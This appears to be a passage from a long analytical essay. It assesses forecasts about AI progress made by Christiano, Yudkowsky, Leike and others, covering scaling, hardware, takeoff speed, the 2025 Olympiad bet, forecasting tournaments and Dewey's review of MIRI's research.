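Gwern's essay also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number appears to be in bits and the second in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. If so, the loss fell by only about a quarter when measured in the same unit. A fairly small change in loss would then have gone with a large change in ability, which makes it even harder to infer one from the other.

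The evidence was now available to anyone, but most people were not persuaded. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that researchers generally found the GPT-3 paper disappointing because such a huge model had achieved only moderate gains on standard tests. Five months later, no other organisation had announced a comparable model even a tenth as large. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not.

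Hooker, then at Google, also saw diminishing returns. She pointed to an image network that had almost twice as many parameters as another but was only about one percentage point more accurate.

These doubts were easier to defend than the silence of researchers who had ignored the subject. The scaling laws implied diminishing returns, and it was still unclear whether a lower loss would eventually produce useful reasoning. But from 2020 onwards, a sceptic needed a reason to expect the trend to stop, or to stop mattering, before it produced important capabilities.

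### The hardware lottery

Hooker's main argument is that an idea can win a "hardware lottery", meaning it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

For decades, most researchers ran their programs on general-purpose processors, which are good at complicated instructions but handle them one at a time and fetch data through a narrow channel. Training a neural network mainly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes many simple operations that could run at once. Researchers were asking for computers built to do this by the early 1980s. Most of the unusual machines that developers built suited logic programming instead, and later chips for neural networks found too few buyers to survive.

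Deep learning got the hardware it needed by accident, from video games. Graphics chips do many simple calculations in parallel to draw a picture, and players bought enough of them to pay for their development. In the 2000s researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks. Hooker compares a Google team that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats in 2012 with another team that did the same task a year later using two cores and four graphics chips.

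If neural networks succeeded because video games created a market for graphics chips, nobody in 1990 could have foreseen it by studying neural networks. Sutton's essay, though published before Hooker's, contains an answer to this argument. Methods that can use more computing power gain whenever computing gets cheaper, whatever kind of chip does the work. For example, statistical methods of speech recognition were beating hand-built ones in the 1970s, long before anyone trained a network on a graphics chip. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence the hardware that companies build, though those who wanted neural-network chips in the 1980s and 1990s had little success.

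Sutton's answer supports a broad forecast better than a narrow one. The speech systems of the 1970s learned from data, but they used hidden Markov models, a type of probabilistic model, rather than neural networks. Someone could therefore have predicted with some confidence that learning would beat hand-written knowledge. They would also have needed luck or inside knowledge about chips to predict that deep neural networks would be the winning kind of learning.

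Without graphics chips, neural networks might still have succeeded, but later. If graphics chips made training 32 times cheaper, and the cost of computing on ordinary processors halved every two years, ordinary processors would have needed five halvings, or ten years, to catch up. AlexNet would then have appeared in about 2022. A ten-year delay would have given MIRI more time to look for its theory and rival methods more time to improve. It would also have put AGI well outside the 15-year period that Christiano considered most important.

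Success can also make an approach harder to replace. Hooker describes capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, since developers might neglect a design for lack of efficient hardware even if it would be better in the long run. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded on different machines. The dominance of neural networks today is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they were the best approach available in 1990.

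### The same rule in other years

Christiano's programme took the machine learning of its day as a model of future AI. We can judge how much credit choosing a model this way deserves by imagining earlier alignment groups that each studied scaled-up versions of the best systems of their time.

| Year | Leading systems | What a group following the rule would have studied | How much would help with today's neural networks |
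|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Expert systems | Machines with millions of hand-written rules | Very little |
| 2000 | Deep Blue in chess, hidden Markov models in speech | Faster search, or larger statistical models | Some |
| 2010 | Hidden Markov models in speech, hand-designed features in vision | Larger statistical models | Some |
| 2016 | Deep neural networks, sometimes combined with search | Larger neural networks | A lot |

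In 1985, a safety group that wanted to study the best AI system of its day would have had an easy choice, because symbolic AI had dominated the field since the 1960s. It would have worried about rules that contradict each other or leave out an important exception. In 2000, the group would have had to decide which system was the best. If it had chosen Deep Blue, it would at least have studied what happens when a powerful search optimizes a badly written goal, which is still a problem in reinforcement learning.

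The result for 2010 counts most against the rule. Neural networks were then known mainly for reading handwritten digits, with one or two million parameters, so a group that wanted the best systems would have passed them over only two years before AlexNet.

After GPT-3 appeared, participants in an online discussion considered what a small group with this plan might have achieved in 2010. One suggested that most of its work would have come to nothing, but that early practical results might have attracted money and talented people, who could have moved to deep learning when it began to succeed. Or the group might have become a laughingstock by 2015 and damaged the whole field. Another thought the group could have created datasets, for example of human preferences, which researchers can keep using when methods change.

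One defence of the rule works for 1985 and 2000 but fails for 2010. A defender could say that the rule is meant for cases in which AGI arrives soon, when it is most likely to resemble existing systems. No AGI appeared within 15 years of 1985 or 2000, so the wrong choice did little harm. But by 2025, 15 years after the 2010 choice, the most capable systems were large neural networks trained on text. If one of them had been AGI, the group would have prepared for the wrong kind of system in the case the rule was designed for.

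A better rule would be to study whatever improves most as computing gets cheaper. In 1985 this would have excluded expert systems, because people had to write the systems' rules by hand, which faster computers didn't speed up. The rule would have avoided the worst mistake, though it wouldn't have singled out neural networks, since search and other kinds of learning also benefit from cheaper computing. Sutton stated it only in 2019, when most of the evidence was in, so it may not have been obvious earlier. But Moravec had reasoned in a similar way in 1998, and so did Christiano in 2016 when he based his estimate on what learning algorithms had achieved with more computing power and data.

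The simple rule therefore worked mostly because of when it was applied. Anyone who applied it between 2013 and 2016 would have chosen neural networks, but most people who applied it earlier would not have. Christiano deserves some credit for relying on a longer record than just the latest success.

His caution also fits the rule's history. If we count 1985, 2000 and 2010 as three failures in three attempts, a traditional formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success on the next attempt by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts:

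$$\frac{0+1}{3+2} = 20\%$$

Three hand-picked dates are a very small sample, and different years would give a different answer. But someone who was nearly certain about neural networks in 2016 would have needed a good explanation of why that year was different from 1985, when expert systems also had money, admirers and a record of practical success. The results in vision, speech and Go supplied part of that explanation, but the strongest part, measurements of how language models improve with scale, did not exist yet.

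## Other forecasts by the same people

The evidence in 2016 supported a cautious bet on neural networks, and Christiano made one. We can learn only a little about his judgement from that bet. But he, Yudkowsky, Amodei and Leike also predicted how developers would train advanced AI, how suddenly it would change the world, and when it would reach certain milestones. The most useful of these forecasts could have been wrong even though deep learning succeeded, so they test something other than the original bet.

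### Reinforcement learning

In 2016, Christiano expected that superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, but he gave no probability. Developers have so far trained models on text prediction first and then with reinforcement learning. According to *What just happened?*, alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all worked in this order.

The forecast is mostly independent of deep learning's success, because it concerns how people would train neural networks, not whether the networks would work. It has not clearly failed, because it covers only superhuman systems. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning when they wanted their models to solve harder problems. If reinforcement learning eventually makes up most of a superhuman system's training, Christiano's forecast will be correct as worded, though he did not foresee how much a network could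 learn from text first.

Many of the best-informed researchers of the time made the same mistake, so this forecast shouldn't count against Christiano alone. Ngo recalls that around 2018 and 2019, the only people at DeepMind who worked on language were teaching characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions.

### Gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In February 2018 Christiano argued that it would be gradual. AI Impacts quotes the test he proposed, which is that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

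Christiano's "slow" takeoff could count as "moderate" under the definitions in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, and moderate if it lasted months or years. Christiano expected a gap of years between AI that produces 50 per cent annual growth and AI that produces 100 per cent.

Christiano reasoned that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of AGI would have almost as large an effect. He therefore expected weaker systems to transform the world before the most powerful ones existed. He thought the best objection was that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a fairly small evolutionary change. He replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will try to make every version useful.

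He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Neither kind of doubling has happened, so nobody can score the forecast yet. Ngo still considers Christiano vindicated in expecting a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally did. He has a point, since language models became useful and earned a lot of money well before any of them could develop its successor without human help.

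The evidence against Yudkowsky's view as of 2021 is weaker. In an online discussion that year, he said that he expected business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and that Christiano expected smooth growth all the way to the end. He thought both of them would predict the near future by extending existing trends. If so, smooth progress up to 2026 was about equally likely on either view, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

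Christiano disagreed. He thought someone with Yudkowsky's view should expect more sudden breaks in ordinary trends, and he offered to bet on almost any of them. He also pointed out that if their near-term predictions were the same, Yudkowsky couldn't claim credit in five years for the world looking as he had predicted. This seems right, and for the same reason Christiano couldn't claim credit either.

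The test might never produce a result. One critic argued that AI could put the future beyond human control before it had much effect on economic growth. If Yudkowsky is right that this would lead to human extinction, no one could measure output afterwards.

Someone can believe in gradual takeoff without expecting neural networks to succeed, as the economist Robin Hanson did in 2008. But the two forecasts are not fully independent, because steady returns from scaling deep learning are a large part of why progress has looked gradual.

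### The Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked hard for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to solve six difficult problems over two days. After an exchange in November 2021, Christiano set out their forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent.

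AI reached that level in July 2025. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an OpenAI researcher reports that a language model worked under the same rules as the students, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Google DeepMind also achieved gold, as *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* describes. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

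Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is 2. An observer who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1. Christiano stated these consequences in advance and described the ratio of 2 as "1 bit of epistemic credit".

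Doubling Yudkowsky's weight probably gives him too much credit. A reader suggested raising it by about 5 per cent instead, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano accepted that doubling the weight was unreasonable as a rule and moved the suggestion to a footnote. Yudkowsky also thought gold unlikely. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored.

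Yudkowsky's opinion may not have been unusual either. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent. Christiano thought this might be true and said it made him uneasy about the bet.

He also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent. By his own estimates, then, the result is evidence against his forecast of gradual takeoff, with an implied likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

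He reasoned that gold would suggest progress depends more on how much engineering effort people put into a problem than on gradual scaling. OpenAI says it used general-purpose techniques and did not build its model for the Olympiad, which fits gradual scaling better than a special-purpose model would have. That could justify a smaller change than he announced, but people write such rules in advance so that they can't choose a convenient interpretation afterwards.

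At the same time, Christiano made a more confident forecast. He gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests, and set a rule for deciding which problem was hardest. In 2025 both companies' systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, so this forecast appears to have held up. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the same outcome, so it can't be used to compare the two forecasters.

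Some readers had expected the two questions to have different answers. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that the five easiest problems of 2015 were of types that suit machines, so a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points without making any progress on the sixth. Christiano agreed that, over four years, one year's problems might well be easy for a computer.

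A neural network won gold at the Olympiad. Yudkowsky had given this a higher probability than Christiano, although Yudkowsky had been scornful of enthusiasm for neural networks in 2008 and Christiano had taken them seriously in 2016. The better forecast about the Olympiad therefore did not come from the person who had been right about deep learning.

### The debate with Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how suddenly AI would become powerful. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with some deep new insights writing an AI in a basement that could reprogram itself, and he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and what Hanson called content, which roughly means data.

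Yudkowsky gave no probability, and no takeoff has happened, so his forecast is technically still open. But it looks much less likely than it did, because the most capable systems now come from companies that spend enormous sums on computing power.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind must be fairly simple. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, replied that this would not make computing power unimportant. Even if 10 million lines of code were enough to train a system with a person's abilities, running the training could still be the main difficulty.

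Yudkowsky maintains that his forecasts held up better than Hanson's. He has acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he argued for, but he thinks this put reality even further from Hanson's view than from his own. Hanson was certainly wrong to praise Cyc, the project to write down common sense by hand, and to expect AI to need many separate modules. Another participant in these discussions thought deep learning had contradicted both men in different ways, which seems fairer than declaring a winner.

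This forecast depends heavily on the success of deep learning. Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks and his confidence in a small team both reflect a belief that insight matters more than scale. Counting them as two separate errors would exaggerate the evidence against him.

### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel's argument went beyond the debate with Hanson. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as though AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this more than to any other intelligent person who had thought about it for a long time, and he gave six examples of what he considered Yudkowsky's overconfidence.

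Two of the example forecasts clearly failed. In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would exceed human abilities "probably around 2008 or 2010". Both dates passed before AlexNet, so neither failure had anything to do with neural networks.

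Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the nanotechnology essay, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel still thinks the example is relevant because Yudkowsky is again confident that a new technology will soon kill everyone. Garfinkel's view is reasonable, although a mistake from 1999 is weak evidence about how someone reasons more than 20 years later.

The other examples are harder to score. In one, Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky, in his debate with Hanson, had found it plausible for economic output to grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. A footnote clarifies that Hanson had raised the figure and that Yudkowsky thought it "doesn't sound right" except for the last stage, after the AI has nanotechnology. Two more examples concern arguments about AI risk that Garfinkel finds weak, and in the last he says that Yudkowsky has not publicly taken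 this record into account.

Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked and said that a full survey would give a better impression. He also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes, so readers need to see the failures. This justifies publishing the list, but the list is still not a fair sample.

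Ngo thought the conclusion was far too strong. He wrote that for anyone who breaks new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people have no such failures because they never made any big claims. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best thinkers in the world on the subject, and thought his main value to others was showing them which ideas to take seriously.

Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having probabilities that deserve unusual weight. Another participant explained that the probabilities matter because preventing a deadly pandemic can save the long-term future in only one case in 10,000 if doom from AI is 99.99 per cent likely, but in more than half of cases if doom is less than 50 per cent likely.

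Ngo's solution was to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give his whole outlook substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent confident in the claims behind his research, and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. A funder who halves his figure and gives it 30 per cent of the weight arrives at

$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.205$$

The research then looks about twice as promising as it would if the funder had ignored him. But halving the figure is only an assumption about how much the funder should correct it. The obvious way to estimate the correction is to check how Yudkowsky's past forecasts turned out, which leads back to Garfinkel's question.

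### When Amodei and Leike expected AGI

Ngo calls Amodei and Leike "literally wrong" for expecting AGI by now, but "directionally correct" because AI improved faster than almost anyone expected.

The best-documented date for AGI is Leike's "about six years" from 2019, or around 2025, though this rests on Ngo's memory. Ngo gives no date for Amodei. He also gives no probabilities, so "about six years" might mean the most likely date or the date by which AGI was more likely than not to arrive.

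Suppose Leike meant that AGI had an even chance of arriving within six years, and that the chance was the same in each year. The probability of still having no AGI after seven and a half years would be

$$0.5^{\,7.5/6} \approx 42\%$$

A sceptic who gave an even chance of AGI within 30 years would have put the chance of no AGI by Leike's date at 84 per cent. The lack of AGI therefore favours the sceptic by a factor of only 2. What language models can now do would probably have surprised the sceptic much more than Leike, and this could easily outweigh that factor. Leike's date was wrong, but he may still have predicted the future better than people who expected little to happen.

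However, getting the direction right can't count as a second success, because the same belief that scaling would work made them right about deep learning. The date is a separate claim about how far scaling would go in a given time, and it was too early by most people's definition of AGI.

### A tournament with many forecasters

These examples come from a few famous people, some of whom are famous because of their forecasts. A tournament that recruited its forecasters in advance avoids much of this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some were experts on a particular threat, such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

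*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, particularly about AI in the long run. The participants tried to persuade one another over four months of discussion, but the opinions of both groups hardly changed.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

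| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Christiano's 8 per cent for the Olympiad was almost the same as the experts' figure, so his miss was typical of informed opinion in 2022. Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

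Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That assumes the results are independent, but they all depended on how quickly language models improved. If the correlation between them were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the four results would count as about 1.2 independent ones under the earlier formula for correlated outcomes, and the ratio would fall to about 3.4 to 1.

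The experts had no such advantage on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Two fields are too few to tell whether the experts on AI understood their subject better, or whether specialists in general are too optimistic about their own field and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI.

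Across all questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse. The typical forecaster did not beat simple formulas that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

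The tournament also tested whether accurate forecasters had distinctive opinions about long-run risk, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A connection may still exist, because 38 questions over three years are a limited test of skill, but the results so far do not show that better forecasters are more or less worried about AI.

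Likewise, even if Christiano or Yudkowsky had clearly predicted test results better than the other, we could not infer from that which of them is right about whether people can align AGI.

### Which forecasts to count

| Forecast | Date and probability | Result by October 2026 | Independent of the success of deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: people will most likely train superhuman prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning | 2016, none given | Partly wrong so far | Mostly |
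| Christiano: gradual takeoff | 2018, about two in three | Open | Partly |
| Christiano: AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022, 8% | Happened | Partly |
| Yudkowsky: the same | 2022, 16% | Happened | Partly |
| Christiano: AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | 2022, 4% | Apparently did not happen | Partly |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology by 2010 | 1999, none given | Wrong | Yes |
| Yudkowsky: his team builds advanced AI by about 2010 | 2001, none given | Wrong | Yes |
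| Yudkowsky: a small team with little computing power makes a sudden leap | 2008, none given | Open, but looks unlikely | Hardly |
| Leike: AGI in about six years | 2019, none given | Wrong by most definitions | Hardly |

Someone can make the record favour either Christiano or Yudkowsky by choosing which forecasts to count, without saying anything false. The success of neural networks and Yudkowsky's early dates favour Christiano. Counting the Olympiad helps Yudkowsky, as does dismissing whatever he wrote before 2003 as juvenile.

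The Olympiad gold medal is the only entry for which both men gave a probability and the result is clear. If the success of neural networks had led an observer to favour Christiano's judgement over Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1, the Olympiad result alone, taken at face value, would bring them back to even. An observer who gave it less weight because neither man had thought hard about the question would still favour Christiano slightly.

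Even the figures in that bet are imprecise. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano said that his estimates of the risk from AI were "very made up", and that he would give different numbers if someone asked him again. If he had said 12 per cent for the Olympiad, the likelihood ratio would have been 1.3.

People also apply different standards to successes and failures. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave credit to Amodei, and also to Hassabis for predicting that deep learning would work and that he could conquer Go. A critic objected that these successes did not amount to a track record, because nobody had fixed the wording or the probabilities in advance. When the same critic later welcomed Garfinkel's list, a defender of Yudkowsky complained that the failures on it were just as informal. The critic replied that informal failures are still relevant when someone claims to have predicted well, which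 is true, but informal successes are relevant too.

Lists of failures are also unfair to people who make many claims. Someone who makes 40 bold claims and gets 34 right has done extremely well, but their six mistakes are enough for a list as long as Garfinkel's. A colleague who made two claims and got one wrong would look better on such a list, despite a much lower success rate.

A fairer comparison would use a rule chosen before anyone looked at the results, such as counting every dated forecast about AI that came with a probability. That rule would exclude much of what Yudkowsky is famous for predicting, as well as Christiano's expectation about reinforcement learning. The remaining forecasts would be too few to rank the two men, but enough to reject the idea that whoever was right about neural networks was also right about everything that followed from them.

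## Judging the reasoning without the result

Christiano and Yudkowsky made too few comparable forecasts for anyone to rank them by results. But we can also examine how each group reasoned, much as an engineer can check the plans of a bridge without waiting to see whether it falls down. Six questions help, and we can answer them without knowing which kind of AI succeeded:

- Did people write down their reasoning before anyone knew the result? Memory is unreliable afterwards.
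- Did they state probabilities? "Promising" can mean 5 per cent or 60.
- Would the recommendation survive other plausible probabilities? If a small change reverses it, its supporters should not have been confident.
- Did they answer the strongest objection, or only an easy one?
- Would the work keep some of its value if its main assumption failed?
- Did they change course when new evidence came?

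A person with good judgement can do badly on these questions, like an experienced doctor who keeps poor notes, and a person with little insight can do well, because anybody can attach numbers to a bad argument. The questions are therefore useful only if written reasoning has some connection with being right. Two studies of forecasters have measured that connection.

### How well explanations predict accuracy

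Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a website where people give probabilities for political events and can explain their forecasts. They collected 55,099 forecasts with explanations from 2,284 people and ranked the people by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. They then trained programs to tell the best forecasters from the worst using only their explanations.

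The programs were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the task included nearly everyone, including many people of middling skill, the best program was right about 65 per cent of the time.

A forecaster's first explanation was already informative about their accuracy. When the best program ranked people by their first explanations, 67 of the top 100 belonged to the more accurate half. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast found 62, and required waiting for the result.

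The better forecasters made more uncertain statements, cited outside sources more often and wrote more about past events. But in Zong and colleagues' study of company earnings forecasts by 19 financial analysts, an analyst's more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements than the same analyst's less accurate ones. Perhaps good forecasters admit uncertainty more often in general, and are more likely to be right when they feel sure. The programs identified the more accurate earnings forecasts about 60 per cent of the time or slightly more.

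Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, looked more directly at the content of the reasoning. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to check 55,463 explanations from a 2011–2015 geopolitical forecasting tournament for 60 patterns, such as using statistics from past cases, oversimplifying, or ignoring contrary evidence. The model gave each pattern 0, 1 or 2 points, and a statistical formula combined the points into one score per explanation.

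The correlation between this score and accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters with at least ten explained forecasts in a season. If scores and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the better-scoring of two random forecasts would be more accurate about 56 per cent of the time, and the better-scoring of two random forecasters about 67 per cent of the time. The score predicts accuracy better for forecasters because luck averages out over many forecasts.

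The score was much better at detecting weak reasoning than at identifying the best reasoning. When the researchers sorted individual forecasts by score, average accuracy improved by 0.09 on the Brier scale within the lowest third, but by only 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the highest. Extreme confidence was one of the clearest warning signs.

GPT-4o might have learned in training how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out, so the researchers also tested the formula on questions from 2025, which had no answers when the training data ended. The correlations were only a little lower, at 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters.

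Human readers were less reliable than the language model in the original tournament. Other forecasters rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness without seeing the probabilities. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the language model's scores on the same explanations. They rated long explanations much higher, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and they hardly penalised extreme confidence. On the 2025 questions, however, people did slightly better than the language model at judging single forecasts, with a correlation of 0.19.

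We can therefore grade reasoning to some extent, but these studies give little basis for ranking two thoughtful research programmes. Half of the tournament explanations had no more than 35 words, and the questions had answers within months. Nobody has shown that the same signs work for a long essay about technology decades away. Christiano's essay and MIRI's agenda are both long and careful, so readers may find them more convincing than they should. The graders were best at detecting poor reasoning, and neither document looks like the hasty, overconfident explanations that scored worst.

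A record of past accuracy, when one exists, is also better evidence than the reasoning. In the tournament, accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the explanation score. The reasoning deserves close attention in AI safety mainly because the records are so short.

### Dewey's review of MIRI

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety research, published an assessment of the part of agent foundations that MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". That work includes the successor problem, decision theory, and the question of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or refute. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes this research as one of the most controversial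 and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

Dewey wrote before OpenAI had trained the first GPT model, so the success of language models could not have influenced his opinion. He and others at Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. He found none of the detailed versions persuasive, so he assessed a simpler one. The simpler case was that if people build a powerful AI without a satisfying account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes in its design, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic.

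He agreed with much of this. His main doubt was whether MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the machines people would build. He put the chance at about 25 per cent, for these reasons:

- He knew of no case in which a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anybody predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, was close to what MIRI wanted, and it did not seem to have been applicable to real systems.
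- Relating such descriptions to the leading systems of 2017 looked extremely difficult. A theorist might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of an ideal reasoner, but the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or fails.
- A practical machine would have to approximate the theory, and the approximation might cost too much or lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

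Dewey also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review some of MIRI's papers, and they were mostly unenthusiastic. But Dewey himself gave MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample. He was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, though few professional philosophers supported it. Deep learning also had few supporters in 2005, so the lack of support is the weakest of his arguments.

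Given these doubts, he gave a 20 per cent chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and little other alignment work was done. He lowered this to 10 per cent because he thought another approach was more promising. In that approach, which he took largely from Christiano, developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed.

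Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied in the comments. He was worried about early design choices that are hard to reverse, and compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C stores text, which still causes security flaws. He did not expect small programming errors to cause a catastrophe. He thought AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, and he considered the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon a better example of useful theory.

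Soares's examples show that basic theory can help engineers a great deal. They are less effective as an answer to Dewey's first point, because none of them involves using a complete description of an ideal agent to repair a real one. MIRI could have made the weaker claim that theory would help researchers think more clearly even if it never produced exact equations. Most of Dewey's objections don't apply to that claim, but it is much harder to test.

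Dewey's review does well on most of the six questions. He gave probabilities, argued against his own view, and said that a successful use of such a theory on an existing system would be most likely to change his mind. He also warned that some of his claims were probably mistaken. His final figure was 10 per cent, but multiplying his 20 per cent by the 25 per cent chance that the alternative was not more promising would give 5 per cent, so he reached it by judgement rather than by formula.

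His recommendation was also less negative than his probabilities might suggest. He wanted at least some of this research to continue, and thought MIRI was about the right size, partly because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect the work. An example with invented numbers shows why neglect matters. Suppose that MIRI's research has a 10 per cent chance of helping and won't happen without a grant. A rival project has a 50 per cent chance of helping, but there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else will fund it. If the projects cost the same and would be equally valuable, a grant to MIRI adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. A grant to the rival adds only

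$$0.50 \times (1 - 0.90) = 5 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The grant to MIRI is better only if its research has more than a 5 per cent chance of helping, so the recommendation reverses for a funder who thinks the chance is 2 per cent.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, an online discussion of the review. She thought MIRI's work was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This is a good reason for a field to support an unpopular programme, but it doesn't make the programme's assumptions more likely to be true.

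The success of neural networks has made Dewey's doubts look better, since he thought MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI resembled the machine learning of 2017. But part of his argument concerned whether such theories had ever helped to fix a real system, which anyone could have checked at the time. That part would have been just as sound if neural networks had stalled.

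### The push of 2020 and 2021

In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked which of MIRI's failed projects had been justifiable given what it knew at the time. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, named "the research push of 2020/2021". The push had produced essentially nothing, but the employee called it "absolutely the right bet" because it was an ambitious attempt at a speculative idea that might have been amazing.

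The employee didn't say what the project was. It may have been the last stage of MIRI's confidential 2017 programme, but the dates do not fit well. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, reports that this programme had "largely failed" and that its leaders were moving on. The project might have been something they tried next.

To judge the reasoning behind either project, an outsider would need to know why its researchers were hopeful and what they tried. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the thinking behind the 2017 programme two years before it failed. It also explained a new policy of keeping research private by default, because MIRI feared that its results might speed up AI. Outsiders therefore could not see most of what MIRI tried.

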